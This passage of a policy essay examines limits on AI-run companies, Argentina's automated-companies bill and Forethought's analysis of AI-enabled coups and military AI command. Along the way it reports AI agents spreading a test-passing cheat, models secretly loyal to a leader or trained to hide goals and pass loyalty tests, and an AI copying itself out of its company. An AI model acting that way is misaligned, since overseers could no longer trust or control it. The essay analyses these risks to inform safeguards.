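Dividing agents into sub-markets could limit how far a cheat spreads, since agents can't copy one they never see. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would also help.

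### Caps that loosen as AI improves

A cap on money or computing power limits an organization's inputs. As AI improves, the same computing power achieves more, so a fixed cap becomes looser over time. Reid and colleagues reproduce measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of the software tasks agents can complete has grown rapidly since late 2024.

Suppose a limit on computing power means that a company could gain at most $20m from a breach, and that penalties deter any breach worth less than $65m. If the same computing power can do twice as much each year and the possible gain grows in proportion, the gain will be $40m after one year and $80m after two. It will pass $65m after about 20 months, and the penalties will then no longer deter the company. After five years the possible gain will be $640m.

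To keep the gain at $20m, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year. A company with 1,000 chips would have to switch off 500 in the first year and another 250 in the second. Companies would lobby hard against this. Regulators have often been slow even to raise limits, which companies want. The CFTC, for example, left its limits for grain in place while the supply grew.

A cap on a company's share of the industry's computing power adjusts automatically as chips achieve more. If everyone's chips achieve twice as much, a company with 5% of the computing power still faces rivals with the other 95%. The cap limits the company's power relative to others, but not the damage it could do to a hospital or a power grid, whose defences may not have improved at the same rate.

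A ceiling on agency would loosen too, since a model that became twice as capable could keep the same score.

Regulators could instead set caps that tighten automatically, for example by halving each year unless the regulator reviews new evidence and renews them. Companies that want a higher limit would then have a reason to supply that evidence.

### Competition from uncapped companies abroad

A country that caps its AI-run companies may lose business to countries that don't. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), written by the inventors of the A-corp, explains that such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable, up to the value of its assets, for harm its agents caused. The bill does not include the A-corp's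 register, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might not be able to find out which company to sue.

The bill stalled for a time. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported that the ruling party revived it in August despite criticism. A Senate committee then heard from experts who disagreed about it, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

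A law like this could weaken A-corps elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI that copied itself out of its company would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. If the AI could act through a foreign company with no register of owners, sellers would have a company to sue, so the AI could buy the computing power.

One response is to apply the cap to every company that sells in the country, wherever it is based. Suppose a company earns a quarter of its profits there and must either accept the cap everywhere or leave. Leaving pays only if being uncapped raises the remaining three quarters of its profits by more than a third. If a group of countries with half the market imposed the same cap, the company's other profits would have to double.

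If AI-run companies gain a lot from size, even that may not be enough, and countries outside the group would gain more by staying out. Tomašev and colleagues call for international standards that leave no safe havens. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognize one another's A-corps if they met minimum rules, with the Basel banking standards as a model.

The same competition can happen inside a country. Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. That could work where customers bear the risk themselves, but they have little reason to pay extra when a breach would mostly harm strangers. In those cases, the cap has to be compulsory.

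## Limits on who can direct government and military AI

A government that caps AI-run companies will also have its own AI systems, and the most dangerous of these may belong to its army. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), written for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a country. They think this could happen in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

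### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. This dependence acts as an unwritten cap on their power, because they can take only as much as enough people will help them take.

Large plots are also hard to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and warning others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 95%.

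A ruler still needs people's cooperation after a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it. A ruler who could replace striking workers and reluctant officials with AI would have less reason to give in, and could also replace his own supporters.

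The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning, and about robots that can replace soldiers. Less capable systems might remove part of the unwritten cap sooner. A 2026 forum post, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, argues that a model like Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption.

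### Three ways to gain control

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is AI that is openly loyal to a leader, meaning its developers have trained it to carry out that person's orders. A president who already commands the army could insist that its robots obey him. Davidson thinks this might be entirely legal under current US law. The robots might also be trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear instruction about what to do when the two conflict. They could be rushed into service during a war scare before anyone settled the question.

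The head of an AI company could also order the systems that build its next model to make that model secretly loyal to him. That model could then make its successors loyal to him too, including those that design weapons. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect.

Davidson sees several obstacles to this plan. Someone could test a stored copy of the model years later and expose the plot. An automated army would also contain hundreds of different systems, which military reviewers would check for foreign sabotage. A president who openly demands loyal robots doesn't face the same risk of discovery.

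The last factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. A small group with much better AI than everyone else could hack the army's robots, or build weapons in automated factories with no workers to report it. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that delay could matter more if AI progress speeds up. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research, software improvements alone will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates.

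### How small a force can carry out a coup

Coups have succeeded with very few soldiers. Forethought cites Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew the president in the 1960s; Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 did so in 1967; and Ghana, where ten were enough in 1981.

These small forces won because the rest of the army did not stop them. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that plotters succeed by convincing each part of the military that the others have already accepted the new regime. That is why they capture radio stations and announce victory early. Davidson therefore thinks that control of a tenth of an automated army could be enough, if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

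This makes it hard to choose a numerical limit for Forethought's main proposal, that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose an army has 10,000 robots and lets each commander direct 500, or 5% of them. If the other robots stay passive, 500 may be enough for a coup. A limit of 50 would be below the smallest force in two of the three historical examples, but still above the ten soldiers in Ghana. It would also require 200 commanders, and any operation with 1,000 robots would need 20 of them to cooperate.

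The army could instead make resistance more likely. Suppose 2,000 robots would defend the legislature against an unauthorized attack, and all robots are equally strong. A plotter would then need more than 2,000 robots, so at least five commanders would have to join him. If each had an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that five chosen commanders all agreed would be one in 100,000. But if the president had appointed loyalists, each with an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agreed would be about 33%.

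Engineers might prefer robots that do nothing when their orders conflict, since this avoids accidental bloodshed, but it would also help a small group of plotters. Robots that resist could, like rival human forces, turn a brief coup attempt into a civil war, possibly because of a mistake. Keeping some human soldiers in the capital would let people decide whether to resist.

### Dividing command

Forethought suggests two ways to divide control of autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each command a small group, so that a general who wanted a large force would need their cooperation. Or a large group could operate together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Requiring joint approval would extend the two-person rule for nuclear weapons to the senior officials who give the orders.

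A more speculative proposal is to ban AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down an insurrection, so a leader who wanted to use force at home would still need their cooperation. Forethought warns that such a rule could have dangerous edge cases and would need extensive testing.

The limits would also have to cover machines that are not officially weapons. If a factory that makes delivery drones could quickly switch to making armed ones, its owner would have a potential army. Forethought therefore wants oversight to depend on what machines can do, whatever their intended purpose.

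Inside AI companies, the rules would have to bind senior executives, who might otherwise demand a model without safeguards or order staff to remove them. Forethought recommends training models to refuse to help with secret loyalties, recording how people use AI inside the company, and requiring more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power. Outside auditors would examine the model, its training data and the code that produced it. Davidson adds that a model's training team should not be able to see the tests for secret loyalties, because the team could teach the model to pass them.

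### Why several suppliers may not be enough

Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier could not carry out a coup. Whether this works depends on how an army combines the suppliers' systems. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its systems, and that controlling a tenth of the army's robots is enough for a coup.

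| Arrangement | Chance that secretly loyal systems control enough robots |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% |
| Two suppliers, with half the robots each | 9.75% |
| Ten suppliers, with a tenth of the robots each | 40% |
| Two suppliers in every robot, one controlling it and one able to shut it down | At most 0.25% |

In this example, dividing the robots among suppliers makes a coup more likely, because each supplier controls enough of them to carry one out. Dividing them would help if a coup needed more than half the army. Davidson suggests the arrangement in the last row, where, for instance, OpenAI's system controls a robot and Anthropic's can shut it down. A disloyal controller could then succeed only if the other system failed to intervene.

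The disadvantage is that either supplier could disable the whole army. Forethought's proposal for a human-controlled off-switch has a similar problem. A plotter who controlled all the switches could turn off every robot that might resist, and would then need only a few soldiers. Different people should therefore hold the switches for different groups of robots.

Suppliers may also share a flaw. Competing weapons companies might all use the leading developer's AI to design their products, and it could put the same hidden loyalty or security weakness in all of them. In the example, this would raise the last row's 0.25% back to 5%. Forethought therefore wants several AI developers to provide the systems that design weapons as well as those that operate them. If one developer is far ahead, though, the army would have to accept weaker designs from the others.

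### Sharing powerful AI without giving it to everyone

To prevent exclusive access, Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI with people who can check one another. They might include a company's board and many of its employees, auditors, legislators from several parties and trusted foreign governments. These people should have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If that is too dangerous, they should at least be able to see how others use the system.

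However, more users mean more chances of theft or misuse. If a developer shares a model with 20 organizations, each with an independent 1% chance a year of letting a criminal use it, the chance of at least one such incident is about 18% a year.

Forethought accepts that some abilities should not be public. It would make AI help with strategy and office work as widely available as possible, but keep weapons research under the supervision of both the executive and the legislature. AI that is good at hacking would first help secure AI developers, governments and essential infrastructure, with several people monitoring its use. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with Glasswing, a programme that let selected organizations use Mythos to find weaknesses in software.

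Legislators and auditors could use a model on the developer's computers instead of receiving its weights. But the developer could then cut off its own overseers, unless the law guaranteed their access.

### One project or several

Some people want the United States to combine its most advanced AI work in a single government project. One project might be easier to protect from spies, and it would not have to release systems early to keep up with domestic competitors. That could reduce the risk of people losing control of AI entirely.

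Forethought advises against centralizing AI development in one project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If one project had much better AI than anyone else, no outsider would have the expertise to check it for secret loyalties. The army and the rest of the government would also depend on a single supplier.

Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed single project could still be safer than the present arrangement, because so little now constrains AI companies or a president who demands unrestricted models from them. He thinks several regulated projects would be safer than either. He also thinks most other precautions, such as audits and monitoring, reduce the risks of both a coup and an AI takeover.

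The choice depends partly on how bad an AI-enabled coup would be compared with AI takeover. Davidson puts the risk of such a coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up", and gives a similar figure for AI takeover. Suppose a single project would reduce the risk of takeover from 10% to 7% but raise the risk of a coup to 15%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the single project is worse, because the combined risk rises from 20% to 22%. If a coup is half as bad as a takeover, the single project is slightly better, because the weighted total falls from 15% to 14.5%.

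The two risks are also connected. Someone staging a coup with AI has to give it a great deal of power and can let only a few people watch it, because most would oppose the plan. An AI with goals of its own could take advantage of that.

### Machines that always follow the law

Training AI to obey the law instead of a leader has a drawback too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally. An automated army that always enforced the law might make illegal breaks like that impossible, including in dictatorships. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much.

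The law can also be unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis. The army could train its systems to accept whatever the highest court decides, but then the judges could stage a coup themselves. Davidson suggests AI could instead predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Forethought considers this promising but not well defined, and recommends testing systems on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before using them.

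### Whether a leader would remove the limits first

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might be able to abolish these limits beforehand. Forethought replies that one person can't remove them all. A supplier might build restrictions into its systems, for example, and a legislature can supervise AI projects. Rules are harder to abolish if they impose little burden and people understand their purpose. Some leaders might also consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity, and limits could prevent such opportunities.

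This last reply is convincing about a leader who drifts toward a coup, but less so about one who plans it. Elected presidents have persuaded voters to remove other checks on their power, and a request to put all military AI under the president could look like an ordinary efficiency reform. The limits would work best if they were adopted before the AI systems were deployed, because anyone who wanted to remove them would then still need human soldiers and officials.

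A supplier's restrictions may also be weaker than Forethought hopes. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models (Grantham-Philips 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). The law in question, the Defense Production Act, lets a president direct private companies to prioritise national defence. A government with such powers can pressure a supplier that refuses, or buy from a more willing competitor.

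### Rules in force by late 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. It requires a review of new weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the quoted phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive binds the armed forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

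In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the review into law. The bill would require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A Pentagon testing office would check that the weapons work properly, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

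The draft was not yet law in the autumn. The full House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. A separate Senate proposal from October would require new reporting on large AI contractors, but its guidance for them would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

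AI companies have also written rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The company reasons, much as Forethought does, that such seizures have historically needed many people's help, and it wants Claude to refuse as some of those people would have. But the constitution does not cover some of Anthropic's specialized models, and the company can change it.

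| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Limit on how many weapons one person can direct |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, but the Pentagon can change it | None |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Not law as of mid-November | None |
| October proposal on AI contractors | Not law when introduced | None |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | In use, but Anthropic can change it | None, though Claude should refuse to help with a coup |

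The military rules mainly address the danger of machines using force without enough human control. A president who personally directed 10,000 robots could satisfy a requirement for human judgment. The Senate draft's requirement that weapons comply with the law would forbid him to use the robots for a coup, but nobody would be left to enforce it if the coup succeeded. The committee also wants a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose duties would include training, doctrine and operations. That could put more of these weapons under the control of fewer people unless Congress also divided the authority to give orders.
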